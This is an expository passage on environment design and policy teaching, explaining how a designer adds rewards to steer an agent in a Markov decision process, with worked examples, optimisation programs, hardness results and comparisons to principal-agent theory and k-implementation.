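# Environment design: steering another agent by changing its rewards, compared with acting in a shared environment

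## The designer, the agent and the added reward

Environment design is the problem of how one party, the designer, can influence another, the agent, whom it cannot command. The designer can watch the agent and change some features of the situation in which the agent chooses, most often by attaching extra rewards to particular outcomes. For example, a teacher might give gold stars for carefully checked homework, or a shop might offer a discount to hesitant customers. The subject belongs to decision theory and game theory, which also cover another way of steering, in which a party leaves the agent's rewards alone, acts in the same environment and relies on the agent to respond.

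The term "environment design" dates to 2008, when Haoqi Zhang and David Parkes, computer scientists at Harvard, published *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*. The paper worked out how to place limited incentives for an agent who makes a long sequence of choices, and presented the result as the start of a larger research programme under that name. A year later, *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, by Zhang, Chen and Parkes, extended the idea to agents who need not face a sequence of choices. *Environment Design in Human Computation*, by Ho, Kuo and Hsu, credited Zhang and Parkes with the concept and applied it to online piecework, where a person who posts tasks can adjust little besides the pay, the choice of task and the wording of the description.

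The subject here is the 2008 problem of environment design, in which an agent has rewards of its own and a designer has a limited power to add to them. Researchers have since used the name for two other problems. One is the redesign of planning domains, which *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, by Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, carries out by removing some of the agent's possible actions. The other is the automatic generation of training levels for learning systems, which *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proposed and *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, by Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), continues.

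### A model of repeated choice

Zhang and Parkes describe the agent's situation with a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions. An MDP has five parts. S is the set of states the agent can be in, and A is the set of actions it can take. P gives the transition probabilities, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R is the reward function, and R(s) is the reward the agent gets for being in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, because the agent multiplies a reward by γ once for every step it has to wait. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

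A policy, written π, is a rule that names an action π(s) for each state. Its worth is the expected sum of the discounted rewards it brings, and the value function V gives that sum for every possible starting state:

V(s) = R(s) + γ · Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′)

The sum runs over all states s′ that could come next. In words, the value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted average value of wherever the policy leads. A companion, the Q function, gives the value of a single departure from the policy, when the agent takes some action a now and follows π from the next step on:

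Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a policy, even though Q itself depends on the policy. In a small problem, one can find it by starting at the end and working backwards.

Take a child who has just finished school. The child can go to the park, which gives a reward of 1.5, and then the day ends. Or the child can take the road, which gives 0, and reach home, which gives 1, and then the day ends. School itself gives 0, every move succeeds with certainty, and γ is 0.9. Working backwards, the park has value 1.5, home has value 1, and the road has value 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. At school the child therefore compares

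- the park: 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35
- the road and then home: 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81

and goes to the park. The parents want the child home. Distance explains only a little of their difficulty, since a home right next to the school would still be worth no more than 0.9 to the child.

The example of the child comes from simulations by Zhang and Parkes, who used a larger map, a four-by-four grid with the school in one corner, home in the opposite corner, a park in the top row and road everywhere else. On the grid, the child can visit the park first and then go home. Zhang and Parkes set the parents' budget so that it was enough to induce this compromise but rarely enough to induce the direct walk home. The small version omits the compromise so that every number can be checked by hand.

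### Adding a reward

The designer observes the agent's behaviour over time, makes limited changes to the environment, and sees whether the agent then behaves differently, but it cannot impose an action. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), a workshop paper of the same summer, describes the aim as getting the desired behaviour quickly and at low cost. Much of artificial intelligence research does the opposite and designs an agent for an existing environment. Zhang and colleagues consider cases where nobody can redesign the agent, because it is a person with settled preferences or a robot with limited hardware.

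When the environment is an MDP and the designer changes only the agent's reward, the problem is called policy teaching. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) covers it at length. The designer chooses an incentive function Δ, which assigns an extra reward Δ(s) to each state s. The agent then plans as if its reward were R + Δ.

Suppose the parents promise a snack at home that is worth 1 to the child. Home now gives 1 + 1 = 2, so the walk home is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 at the school gate. This is more than the park's 1.35, so the child goes home. A snack worth 0.5 would have raised the value of the walk home only to 0.81 × 1.5 = 1.215, and the child would still have gone to the park. The parents would have gained nothing from that promise, though they wouldn't have had to provide the snack.

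A designer with unlimited means would have an easy life, so Zhang and Parkes restrict Δ. They call an incentive function admissible if it meets the designer's limits, which in their main definition are a cap on spending and a ban on punishments. To apply the cap, the designer computes the value of the incentives alone, by the same recursion as before:

V_Δ(s) = Δ(s) + γ · Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · V_Δ(s′)

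Here π is the policy the agent follows once the incentives are in place. The cap requires V_Δ(start) ≤ Dmax, where the start state is the school and Dmax is the budget. The ban on punishments requires Δ(s) ≥ 0 in every state. Zhang and Parkes add a limit on the incentive in any single state, which the workshop paper leaves out.

For the snack worth 1, the value of the incentive at the school gate is 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, because the definition discounts the designer's payments by the agent's γ. This is within a budget of 1 but exceeds a budget of 0.8. Parents who count the snack at full price no matter when they pay for it would want a different definition. Zhang and Parkes allow for other definitions of admissibility and say that their methods do not depend on this one.

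If punishments were allowed, the budget would hardly matter in this example. The parents could attach a penalty of 1 to the park, perhaps a scolding, which would reduce the park's value to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The child would then go home for 0.81 and never incur the penalty, so the parents would use none of their budget. The ban on punishments is a modelling choice, and Zhang and colleagues relax it in a later application, where the designer may raise or lower an agent's costs within bounds.

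The two 2008 papers give the designer different aims. In the workshop paper, the designer looks for incentives that produce one target policy, such as "come straight home". In the other, the designer has its own reward function, G, and wants whichever attainable policy yields the most of it. In Zhang and Parkes's simulation, for example, the parents lose between 0.5 and 1.5 when the child is in the park and gain between 2 and 4 when the child gets home. With only two routes to choose from, the two aims coincide. On the grid they can differ, because parents who cannot offer enough reward to induce the direct walk home may still benefit from inducing the detour.

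### What the theory assumes about the agent

Zhang and Parkes number their assumptions, which makes it easy to see where the theory might fail. Two are technical assumptions that the states and actions are finite and that the agent's rewards stay below some known size. The rest describe the agent's mind and what the designer can observe of it.

The agent is a planner, meaning that it can work out the optimal policy and follows it. Zhang and Parkes call this assumption fundamental but interpret it loosely. The agent need not understand its own preferences or adjust at once when the rewards change, as long as it settles in the long run into the behaviour that serves it best. For example, a child who takes a week to notice that the snack is worth the walk still satisfies the assumption.

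The agent's own reward is stable, so the child likes the park as much on Friday as on Monday. The agent also values incentives additively, which economists call having quasilinear preferences. A snack worth 1 raises the reward at home by exactly 1 and doesn't change how much the child likes the park or home itself. A child who resents being bribed violates this assumption, even if they like the snack.

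The agent is also assumed to be myopic about the designer. It looks ahead within the MDP, weighing the road now against home later, but ignores how its present behaviour affects the incentives the designer will offer in future. A shrewder child might notice that a week of going to the park makes the parents raise their offer, and so have a reason to go there today even though going home already brings a higher reward. For a child, this is probably the least plausible of the assumptions.

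Zhang and Parkes admit that the assumptions of perfect planning, stable rewards and myopia are hard to satisfy. They argue that mild violations pose no major problem, as when an agent can almost plan, has an almost constant reward and thinks mostly about the current interaction. This is a reasonable expectation, but they do not prove how mild the violations must be. They do report in a footnote that a simple teaching rule can still succeed with a forward-looking agent that is patient enough.

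The designer observes the agent's policy, which strictly means that it knows what the agent would do in every state, including those the agent never visits. Parents see only the route their child takes, so if the child always heads for the park, they don't learn what it would do halfway home. Zhang and Parkes reply that the designer can instead use samples of the agent's movements, which give it an approximate picture of the agent's reward.

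The designer also knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Knowing the discount factor is a strong requirement. If the child's γ is 0.7, the snack worth 1 makes the walk home worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.98, while the park is worth 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. The child goes to the park, and parents who had assumed a γ of 0.9 may wrongly conclude that they had misjudged how much the child likes the park. In most of this work, the designer knows everything except the agent's reward, which it must infer from behaviour.

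### The general framework

An MDP with added rewards is one case of a broader scheme in which Zhang and colleagues break any single-agent environment design problem into six components. They illustrate the components with the example of getting a website's users to contribute content. One component, the agent model, consists of parameters θ, which represent the agent's preferences and capabilities, and an agent function f, which maps θ and the environment to the decisions the agent might make.

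| Component | The child | The website of Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, e | School, park, road and home, and the moves between them; no added rewards at first | The site |
| Agent model: parameters, θ | The child's own rewards: 1.5 at the park, 0 on the road, 1 at home | The user's preferences over parts of the site, and time available to spend online |
| Agent model: function, f | Follow the policy with the highest value, given γ = 0.9 | Act on the site so as to maximise utility |
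| Environment change, Δ | An extra reward in some state, such as a snack worth 1 at home | Adding, removing or moving parts of the interface |
| Admissibility condition | No negative rewards; discounted payments of at most Dmax | Changes stay within the template and keep the main components |
| Environment transition function, F | The promised rewards become part of what the child faces | How the interface changes |
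| Goal function, G | 1 if the child goes home, 0 if not | Value from users being on the site and contributing |

The child's own rewards belong to the agent model, while the promised snack belongs to the environment. The parents change what the child will find at home but leave its liking for the park at 1.5. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction in an application to linear programming, where an agent minimises the sum of internal costs, which reflect its preferences, and external costs such as time, distance or money. The designer can change only the external costs. In this literature, then, changing an agent's rewards means changing the total that the agent adds up without changing its preferences.

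If the designer knows θ, Zhang and colleagues call the problem static. The designer looks for the admissible change that does best in the worst case:

maximise over Δ the minimum over x of G(x, Δ)

where x runs over the decisions in f(θ, F(e, Δ)), that is, everything the agent might choose in the changed environment. The minimum deals with ties. If the incentive leaves the child exactly indifferent between park and home, the parents have to reckon with the park. When θ is at least partly unknown, the problem becomes dynamic, and the designer must learn about the agent over repeated rounds.

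The goal function can include more than the indicator in the table. It can subtract the cost of the change. It can also depend on θ, which allows for a designer who cares about the agent's welfare. For example, parents who care about their child's welfare would count the child's lost afternoon in the park against their plan.

A designer might also change more than rewards. In the general definition that Zhang and Parkes gave in the workshop paper, a change to the environment can also alter the available states, the actions and the transition probabilities. Suppose the parents persuade the town to lock the park gate on half of all afternoons, at random, and a child who finds it locked has nothing else to do until the day ends. The park is now worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.675, which is less than the 0.81 for going home, so the child goes home even without a snack. *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*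 studies a teacher who modifies the dynamics of the environment and weighs the size of the modifications against how closely the learner's behaviour matches the desired policy.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Computational Environment Design*, Zhang (2012) extends the idea to social and economic systems on the Internet, where the designer shapes interfaces, workflows, feedback and rules. Designers of such systems already test variants on their users and keep the one that works best. Zhang objects that they mostly do this by hand, making small improvements, and may never look at the part of the design space that contains a better solution.

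Most of the exact theory concerns added rewards because an incentive is simply added to the agent's existing reward, so the designer can describe the rewards that would produce a given policy with a set of linear inequalities. Zhang and Parkes warn that when the designer can also change actions and transitions, finding the set of environments that would produce the policy may take much more computation.

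### Two neighbouring theories

Economists had studied the influence of one party on another long before 2008, and two of their theories come close enough to cause confusion.

In mechanism design, a central authority writes the rules of a game for agents who hold private information. The agents report that information, truthfully or not, and the rules determine an outcome from their reports, as in an auction. Parents using mechanism design would ask each of their children how much an afternoon in the park is worth to them, then apply a rule announced in advance to decide where everyone goes. They would need a rule that gives the children no reason to exaggerate. In environment design, according to Zhang and colleagues, the designer infers private information from what agents do over repeated interactions, and the agents take the final actions. The parents would therefore neither collect reports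 nor select the outcome.

A designer could ask the agent about its rewards, and Zhang and Parkes grant that direct questions have worked well in some settings, including auctions for bundles of goods. But they object that an agent in an MDP would have to either put a number on each state, though states matter to it largely because of what they lead to, or rank whole policies, few of which it has ever considered. They also object that questioning is intrusive, and that a designer who cannot dictate the agent's actions has little reason to think it can make the agent answer questions. This second objection is convincing for a website and its visitors. Parents can ask their child, but an answer such as "the park is much better" doesn't tell them whether the park is worth 1.5 or 3.

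Other researchers distinguish environment design from mechanism design differently. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes environment design as modifying the surroundings and mechanism design as writing the rules of the game. It places its own method, which intervenes on one selected agent in a team, closer to mechanism design. A promised snack could count as either under this distinction, because it can be described as a feature of the house or a rule of the household. It can be classified clearly using Zhang and colleagues' test, which is based on who reports and who acts.

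Principal-agent theory is more closely related to environment design. It asks how a principal, such as an employer, can write a contract that aligns an agent's interests with the principal's own. The standard difficulty is moral hazard, where the employer sees the sales figures but not how hard the employee worked. In most of these models, though, the employer knows the employee's preferences, such as how much the employee dislikes effort. The parents, by contrast, can see where the child goes but do not know how much the child likes it there. Zhang and colleagues add that their designer meets the agent repeatedly, which gives it a chance to learn the missing preferences, and that the designer can offer or change things other than money.

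They also compare their problem with k-implementation, which Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz posed in 2003. In k-implementation, an outside party promises payments to the players of a game to change how they play. The game takes place once, and the outside party knows it in full and can promise as much as it likes. When there are several players, it may never have to pay some of those promises, because a promise can change one player's choice by covering an outcome that the other players then avoid. The designer in the 2008 paper has a fixed budget and is uncertain about what the agent wants.

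The contrast with principal-agent theory was fair to the standard models of the time, which Zhang and Parkes described as mostly set in simpler environments than an MDP. It has since weakened, because sequential choice no longer separates the two fields. *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (2023) studies a principal and an agent who communicate, act, and move together from state to state over a finite number of periods, both looking ahead to their total payoffs. Its agent is therefore far-sighted, which the myopia assumption in the 2008 theory rules out.

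## Finding the cheapest added reward when the agent's own reward is known

Zhang and Parkes begin with a designer who already knows the agent's reward. They don't expect this to happen often, but their method for an unknown reward repeats the same calculation with a guess in place of the true reward. The designer can quickly find the cheapest incentives for a single target policy, even in a large MDP, but nobody knows a fast general way to find the best behaviour that a budget can buy.

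### Inducing one chosen policy

Let π_T be the target policy and R_T the total reward that the agent faces once the incentives are in place. The designer solves a linear program, which is an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns:

minimise V_Δ(start)

subject to

- R_T(s) = R(s) + Δ(s), in every state s
- Σ P(s, π_T(s), s′) · V_T(s′) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_T(s′) + ε, in every state s and for every action a other than π_T(s)
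- V_Δ(start) ≤ Dmax, and Δ(s) ≥ 0 in every state s

The objective is to minimise the discounted cost of the incentives under the target policy. The equation for R_T adds the incentives to the agent's own reward, and the last line caps spending and rules out punishments.

The inequality with ε makes the target policy optimal. V_T(s′) is the value, under R_T, of being in state s′ and following the target policy from there. In every state, the target action must lead to a better future than any other action would, assuming the agent follows the target policy afterwards. The inequality can leave out the current state's reward because the agent collects it whatever it does next. It needs to cover only single departures from the target policy because, in an MDP, a policy that no single departure can improve is optimal.

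The program is linear only because the designer has fixed the target policy in advance. A fixed policy visits each state with fixed probabilities, so its value is a weighted sum of the rewards. Each state's weight is the expected discounted number of visits to it. From the school gate, for example, the walk home gives a weight of 1 to the school, 0.9 to the road, 0.81 to home and 0 to the park.

The slack ε is a small positive number that rules out ties. Without it, the cheapest incentives would leave the agent indifferent between the target policy and some alternative, which it might then choose. If the program has no solution for a given ε, no admissible incentives make the agent prefer the target policy by that margin, though a smaller margin might still be possible.

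In the example of the child, only the school gate offers a choice. The road is worth Δ(road) + 0.9 × (1 + Δ(home)) to the child on arrival, and the park is worth 1.5 + Δ(park). The inequality therefore becomes

Δ(road) + 0.9 · Δ(home) ≥ 0.6 + Δ(park) + ε

and the parents want to minimise Δ(school) + 0.9 · Δ(road) + 0.81 · Δ(home). A payment at the park would work against them, and a payment at school would reach the child on either route, so they set both to 0. If they pay only on the road, perhaps with a stop at a bakery, the payment must exceed 0.6. If they pay only at home, it must exceed 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3. The present value of the payment on the road is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and that of the payment at home is 0.81 × 2/3 = 0.54.

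With a slack of ε = 0.01, which Zhang and Parkes used in their simulations, the two payments rise slightly to 0.61 and about 0.678, and either one costs 0.549. The snack worth 1 in the earlier example cost 0.81, so the parents were paying about 50% more than they needed to.

### Why the two payments cost the same

The child can always go to the park and collect 1.35. The parents cannot punish the child for this, so they have to make the walk home worth at least 1.35. The child already values the walk at 0.81, so the parents must add 0.54. A reward given at home has to be larger to make up for the child's longer wait, but V_Δ discounts the parents' added rewards by the same γ, so the discounted total is still 0.54. The total is also the same if the parents split the reward, with 0.3 on the road and 1/3 at home.

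By the same reasoning, to get the agent to follow any target policy, the designer must add reward worth at least the difference between the most the agent could get under its own reward and what that policy would give it without incentives.

The location of a payment matters more when the routes overlap. Suppose the child can walk home from the park in one step, as from the road. Without incentives, the detour is then worth 1.35 + 0.81 = 2.16 to the child. A snack at home adds the same amount to the detour and to the direct walk, so no snack is large enough to keep the child out of the park. A payment on the road still works, but now it has to exceed 1.5.

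Where the reward is added also matters when the agent misjudges its environment. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, study a designer who knows the true transition probabilities and an agent who plans with wrong ones. Working backwards from the last step, the designer solves a linear program for each state and action to find the least payment that makes the agent choose that action, then selects the action that is best for the designer in each state. The program uses both sets of probabilities because the agent's beliefs determine which payments will persuade it, while the true probabilities determine what the designer will pay.

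Suppose the child is certain that the road leads home, but on half of afternoons a friend's family takes the child in and the day ends there, with no reward. A promise of just over 2/3 at home still persuades the child. The parents expect to pay only 0.81 × 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.27, whereas a payment on the road would still cost them 0.54. The child is worse off, because the walk is really worth 0.675 and the park would have given 1.35. Yılmaz and colleagues found the same pattern on average over 20 randomly generated problems with five states, three actions and three steps. When the agent's model was wrong, the designer promised more but paid less, and the agent received less than it expected. A designer who looks only for the cheapest incentives will therefore exploit an agent's mistakes wherever it can.

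### Policies that rewards on states cannot induce

Incentive functions of the form Δ(s) cannot induce some policies, whatever the budget. Zhang and Parkes give an example with two states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Imagine a child in a flat with two rooms, A and B, whose parents want it to stay in whichever room it is in. The child strictly prefers staying in A only if being in A is worth more than being in B, and strictly prefers staying in B only if the reverse is true, so it cannot strictly prefer staying in both cases. If the parents put a toy in A, a child in B moves to A, and if they put equally good toys in both rooms, the child has no reason to prefer staying to moving.

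The limitation disappears if the designer can reward pairs of states and actions. The parents can then praise the child for staying put. If the praise is worth 1 each time, the child has no other rewards and γ is 0.9, staying forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Moving once and staying from then on is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the child stays in whichever room it is in. Zhang and Parkes note that rewards on state-action pairs can strictly induce every policy, and that all their results also hold for such rewards.

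Rewards on state-action pairs also let the designer pay exactly the minimum. In every state where the target action differs from the agent's favourite, the designer pays the agent exactly what it loses by taking the target action once. At the school gate this is 1.35 − 0.81 = 0.54, which the parents pay as the child sets off down the road. Under the smallest bonuses that induce a policy, the agent ends up with exactly the value it would have had without any bonus, a result that *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) describes as surprising. The child gets 1.35 from either the paid walk home or the park, so all of the benefit from the arrangement goes to the parents.

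### The best behaviour a budget can buy

A designer with its own reward function G wants the policy that yields the most G among those it can induce within its budget of added reward. When the agent makes only one choice, finding the best option adds little difficulty. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) presents the standard method, in which a principal solves one linear program for each action the agent could take and keeps the action that leaves the principal best off. In an MDP, the designer would need one program for each policy. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5^20 policies, about 95 trillion.

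Zhang and Parkes prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method that solves every case is unlikely to exist. If some method could solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem, it could be used to solve a large family of famous problems in polynomial time too, and nobody has found a way to do that. Their proof starts from one member of the family, the knapsack problem. A hiker has n items, where item i has value v_i and weight c_i. The hiker must choose the items with the greatest total value whose total weight does not exceed a capacity C.

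Zhang and Parkes turn any knapsack problem into one of policy teaching. The agent passes the n items one by one and takes or leaves each. There are 2n + 2 states: a start state, two states for each item (taken or left) and an end state. Taking item i gives the agent a reward of −c_i / γ^i and the designer a reward of v_i / γ^i. The agent reaches item i after i steps, so dividing by γ^i cancels the discounting, and seen from the start, taking the item is worth −c_i to the agent and v_i to the designer. Without added reward, the agent takes nothing. To make it take item i, the designer has to add reward with a present value of c_i. A designer with a budget of C must therefore choose which items to add reward for, and the best choice solves the knapsack problem.

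For example, suppose the child faces three chores after school and the parents have a budget of 4:

| Chore | Cost to the child | Value to the parents |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the garage | 3 | 5 |
| Washing the dishes | 2 | 3 |
| Walking the dog | 2 | 3 |

The garage gives the parents the most value per unit of payment. If they pay for it, they have 1 left, too little for another chore, and their total value is 5. If they pay for the dishes and the dog, they spend the whole budget and get a value of 6. With three chores they can compare all eight combinations, but every extra chore doubles the number of combinations.

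In this formulation, the designer counts only the value of the behaviour and gains nothing from unspent budget. Zhang and Parkes show that the problem remains NP-hard if the designer subtracts its payments from its gains, but they leave open the case where it does so without a spending cap. If the designer can reward state-action pairs, the minimum price settles this case. The designer's net gain is its own value from the policy plus the agent's value from the policy, minus a constant, so the designer can maximise it by solving an ordinary MDP with reward G + R. The parents would choose the route that is best for the family as a whole and pay the child to take it. A cap makes the problem hard because it forces the designer to choose among improvements that would each be worth their price.

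### The mixed integer program

Zhang and Parkes solve the capped problem with a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For every state s and action a, they introduce a variable X(s, a), which is 1 if the induced policy takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. In each state, exactly one of these variables equals 1.

They need these variables because the designer's payments and gains both depend on the induced policy, which is now an unknown. The designer's value in state s, for instance, is the sum over all actions of Q_G(s, a) · X(s, a), where Q_G is the Q function for the designer's reward. This multiplies two unknowns, which a linear program doesn't allow. Zhang and Parkes replace the product with a pair of inequalities:

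Q_G(s, a) − M · (1 − X(s, a)) ≤ V_G(s) ≤ Q_G(s, a) + M · (1 − X(s, a))

Here M is a large constant. If X(s, a) is 1, the terms with M vanish and V_G(s) must equal Q_G(s, a). If X(s, a) is 0, the inequalities are too loose to have any effect. Similar inequalities track the designer's payments. For the agent's own value, Zhang and Parkes also require V(s) ≥ Q(s, a) for every action, so that X(s, a) can be 1 only for one of the agent's best actions. They set each M as small as they safely can, because an unnecessarily large M slows the solver.

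In the child's case, the only choice is whether X(school, road) or X(school, park) equals 1. If the road variable is 1, the added rewards must total at least 0.54, which fits within a budget of 1 but not 0.5. A problem with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 binary variables, and a solver has to search their combinations, though it can rule out many at once.

Zhang and Parkes ran the program on a Pentium IV computer with 2 gigabytes of memory, using a commercial solver. Problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds, and problems with 20 states took 4 to 7 minutes. The four extra states multiplied the time by between 12 and 21, so it roughly doubled with each state. Computers and solvers are much faster now than in 2008, but at that rate a thousandfold speedup would let the program handle only about ten more states in the same time. The program is useful for small problems and for checking faster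 methods, but a website with thousands of pages would need a different method.

### Accepting any policy from a set

A designer may only want to rule out certain behavior, such as a few dangerous actions. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) show that this is much harder than inducing one exact policy, though it might seem easier. They call the policies that the designer tolerates "admissible", but "acceptable" is clearer here because Zhang and Parkes apply "admissible" to incentives.

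Their designer specifies acceptable actions for each state and changes the reward function so that every policy within ε of the best is acceptable. The designer may raise or lower rewards, but tries to keep the Euclidean distance between the old and new reward functions small (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The designer also wants the agent to do well by the original reward.

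Banihashem and colleagues prove that even an approximate answer is hard to find. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems whose minimum cost is at most ξ from problems whose minimum cost is more than ξ · √((|S| · |A|)^(1−p)), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With p = 0.5 and 10,000 state-action pairs, this is a factor of 10. The result holds even if the designer ignores the agent's performance and cares only about cost. This makes the problem harder to approximate than the knapsack problem, where simple rounding quickly gives a near-optimal answer.

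The acceptable set can contain exponentially many policies, and the designer has to find one it can induce with a small reward change. Banihashem and colleagues give an efficient method for a single target policy, which finds a reward change close to the smallest that would induce it.

The difficulty also disappears if the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately. Suppose a child chooses between cake, worth 5, and an apple, worth 3, and only the apple is acceptable. The cheapest change lowers the cake to 4 and raises the apple to just above 4, which costs about 1.41 (√(1² + 1²)). Raising the apple alone would cost about 2. Two small changes cost less than one large change under this measure, so it fits a programmer editing a reward function better than parents paying for snacks.

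For the general case, Banihashem and colleagues propose a local search. It starts from the acceptable policy that performs best by the original reward, forbids one of that policy's actions, finds the best policy that remains, and keeps the new policy if it gives a better balance between performance and the size of the reward change. They tested the search in three small grid worlds. In one of them, the agent likes to walk on grass that the designer wants to protect. The best acceptable policy went around the grass to the agent's preferred goal and scored 9.46, where lower is better. The search found a policy that scored 7.92 by leading to a different goal, which is worth less to the agent but requires a smaller change to the rewards. The search never does worse than its starting point, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best solution.

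### Faster methods for special cases

Ben-Porat and colleagues return to the problem of a designer with its own reward function and a budget, and ask when it can be solved approximately in reasonable time. The designer adds bonuses to state-action pairs in an undiscounted MDP with a finite number of steps. The budget limits the sum of all the bonuses, including those in states the agent may never reach. If several policies are equally good for the agent, it follows the one that is best for the designer. They show that the problem is still NP-hard, and give algorithms for two kinds of MDP.

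One kind is an MDP with deterministic transitions, where each action has only one possible result. Here the designer can induce a policy with a budget of B exactly when the policy's value to the agent, before any bonus, is at most B below the agent's best. In one of their examples, the agent's favourite route is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the designer. Another route is worth 7 to the agent and 3.5 to the designer, and a third is worth 6 to the agent and 5 to the designer. The designer can therefore get 3.5 with a budget of 1, or 5 with a budget of 2.

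Their algorithm for this case works backwards from the final states. In each state it lists the pairs of values that the agent and the designer could still obtain, and deletes any pair that is worse than another for one of them and no better for the other. At the start state it discards the pairs that fail the budget test and picks the remaining pair that is best for the designer. The lists could become exponentially long, so the algorithm rounds all rewards to multiples of a small number ε. Over H steps, it needs a budget of B + Hε and comes within Hε of the best result possible with B. In an MDP without loops, its running time is on the order of (|S| · |A| · H / ε) · log(|A| · H / ε), which grows in proportion to the number of states.

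The other kind is a tree, where chance may decide what follows an action but only one route leads to each state. The designer has to divide its budget among branches before it knows which one the agent will reach. Ben-Porat and colleagues' algorithm relies on the fact that the smallest bonuses leave the agent's value unchanged. The bonus needed in a given state therefore doesn't depend on bonuses further down the tree, and the algorithm can calculate it once. For any small α, the algorithm does at least as well as the best solution for budget B while spending at most B · (1 + α). Its running time grows with the cube of |S| / α, so high precision takes a long time in a large tree.

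Neither algorithm covers MDPs that both involve chance and have several routes to the same state, as most realistic problems do. Gradient methods, a common fallback, are hard to use here because they improve a solution through small adjustments, and a small adjustment to an incentive usually doesn't change what the agent does. The child ignores a snack worth 0.66 and goes home for one worth 0.67, so a search that starts at 0.3 finds no sign that a larger snack would work.

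One remedy is to assume that the agent's behaviour changes smoothly as payments change. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025), in which a designer uses payments to tell two agents apart, assumes that agents choose better actions more often but not always. With a moderate amount of randomness (a softmax temperature of 0.1), the probability that the child goes home is about 0.5% without a snack, 50% with a snack worth 2/3, and 94% with a snack worth 1. The designer can calculate how much a slightly larger payment would help, because each unit of payment raises an action's value by the discounted number of times the agent can expect to collect it.

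Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, use a gradient method to choose the rewards a designer adds for several agents at once. Each agent solves its own MDP and ignores the others, but the designer's reward depends on what they all do together. Wei and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point, where no small adjustment brings an improvement. This guarantee is much weaker than those of Ben-Porat and colleagues, because a much better solution may exist elsewhere. Wei and colleagues also assume that indifferent agents do what the designer prefers, so a snack worth exactly 2/3 would count as a success.

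Other recent work changes what the designer can see or how strict the budget is. In *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024), the designer sees the states that the agent's actions lead to, but not the actions. Payments that depend only on the current state and its outcome are then hard to compute and inferior to payments that can also depend on the history. With history-dependent payments, an efficient algorithm gets negligibly close to the best result. In *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (2026), the designer hires workers one after another and must never exceed its budget. Finding the best plan is NP-hard even if each worker has only two possible actions. For any fixed number of actions, an efficient method guarantees slightly less than one sixteenth of the best possible value.

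### Promises that nobody has to pay

With a single agent, the designer has to deliver any added reward that steers the agent toward the target policy. Offering a reward that the agent would collect only by leaving that policy doesn't help, because it makes leaving more attractive. In k-implementation, the agents' rewards depend on one another's choices, so the designer can gain by offering rewards that go uncollected when every agent follows the target.

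Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, a later version of the work they first presented in 2003, illustrate this with two agents who each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent who has the fast provider to itself gets 6, and one who has the slow provider to itself gets 4. If both choose the same provider, its speed halves, and so do their payoffs. The designer wants them to choose different providers. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast one, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. In the table, agent 1's payoff comes first:

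| | Agent 2 chooses fast | Agent 2 chooses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses fast | 3, 3 (with the promise: 13, 3) | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 chooses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 (with the promise: 2, 12) |

Before the promises, each agent's best choice depends on what the other does. With the promises, agent 1 does better with the fast provider whatever agent 2 chooses, since 13 is more than 4 and 6 is more than 2. Agent 2 does better with the slow provider whatever agent 1 chooses, since 4 is more than 3 and 12 is more than 6. So agent 1 chooses fast and agent 2 chooses slow, they don't collide, and the designer owes nothing.

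Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that agents avoid dominated strategies, meaning strategies for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. A promise "k-implements" a set of outcomes if such agents always end up in the set and the designer never pays them more than k in total. The designer must be able to see what the agents did, and the agents must believe that the designer will pay. The example depends mainly on this belief, because if agent 2 doubts the promise, it may choose the fast provider, and the designer then owes agent 1 the full 10.

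For a single target outcome z, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove a formula for the lowest possible k:

k(z) = the sum, over all agents, of the most that each agent could gain by deviating from z alone

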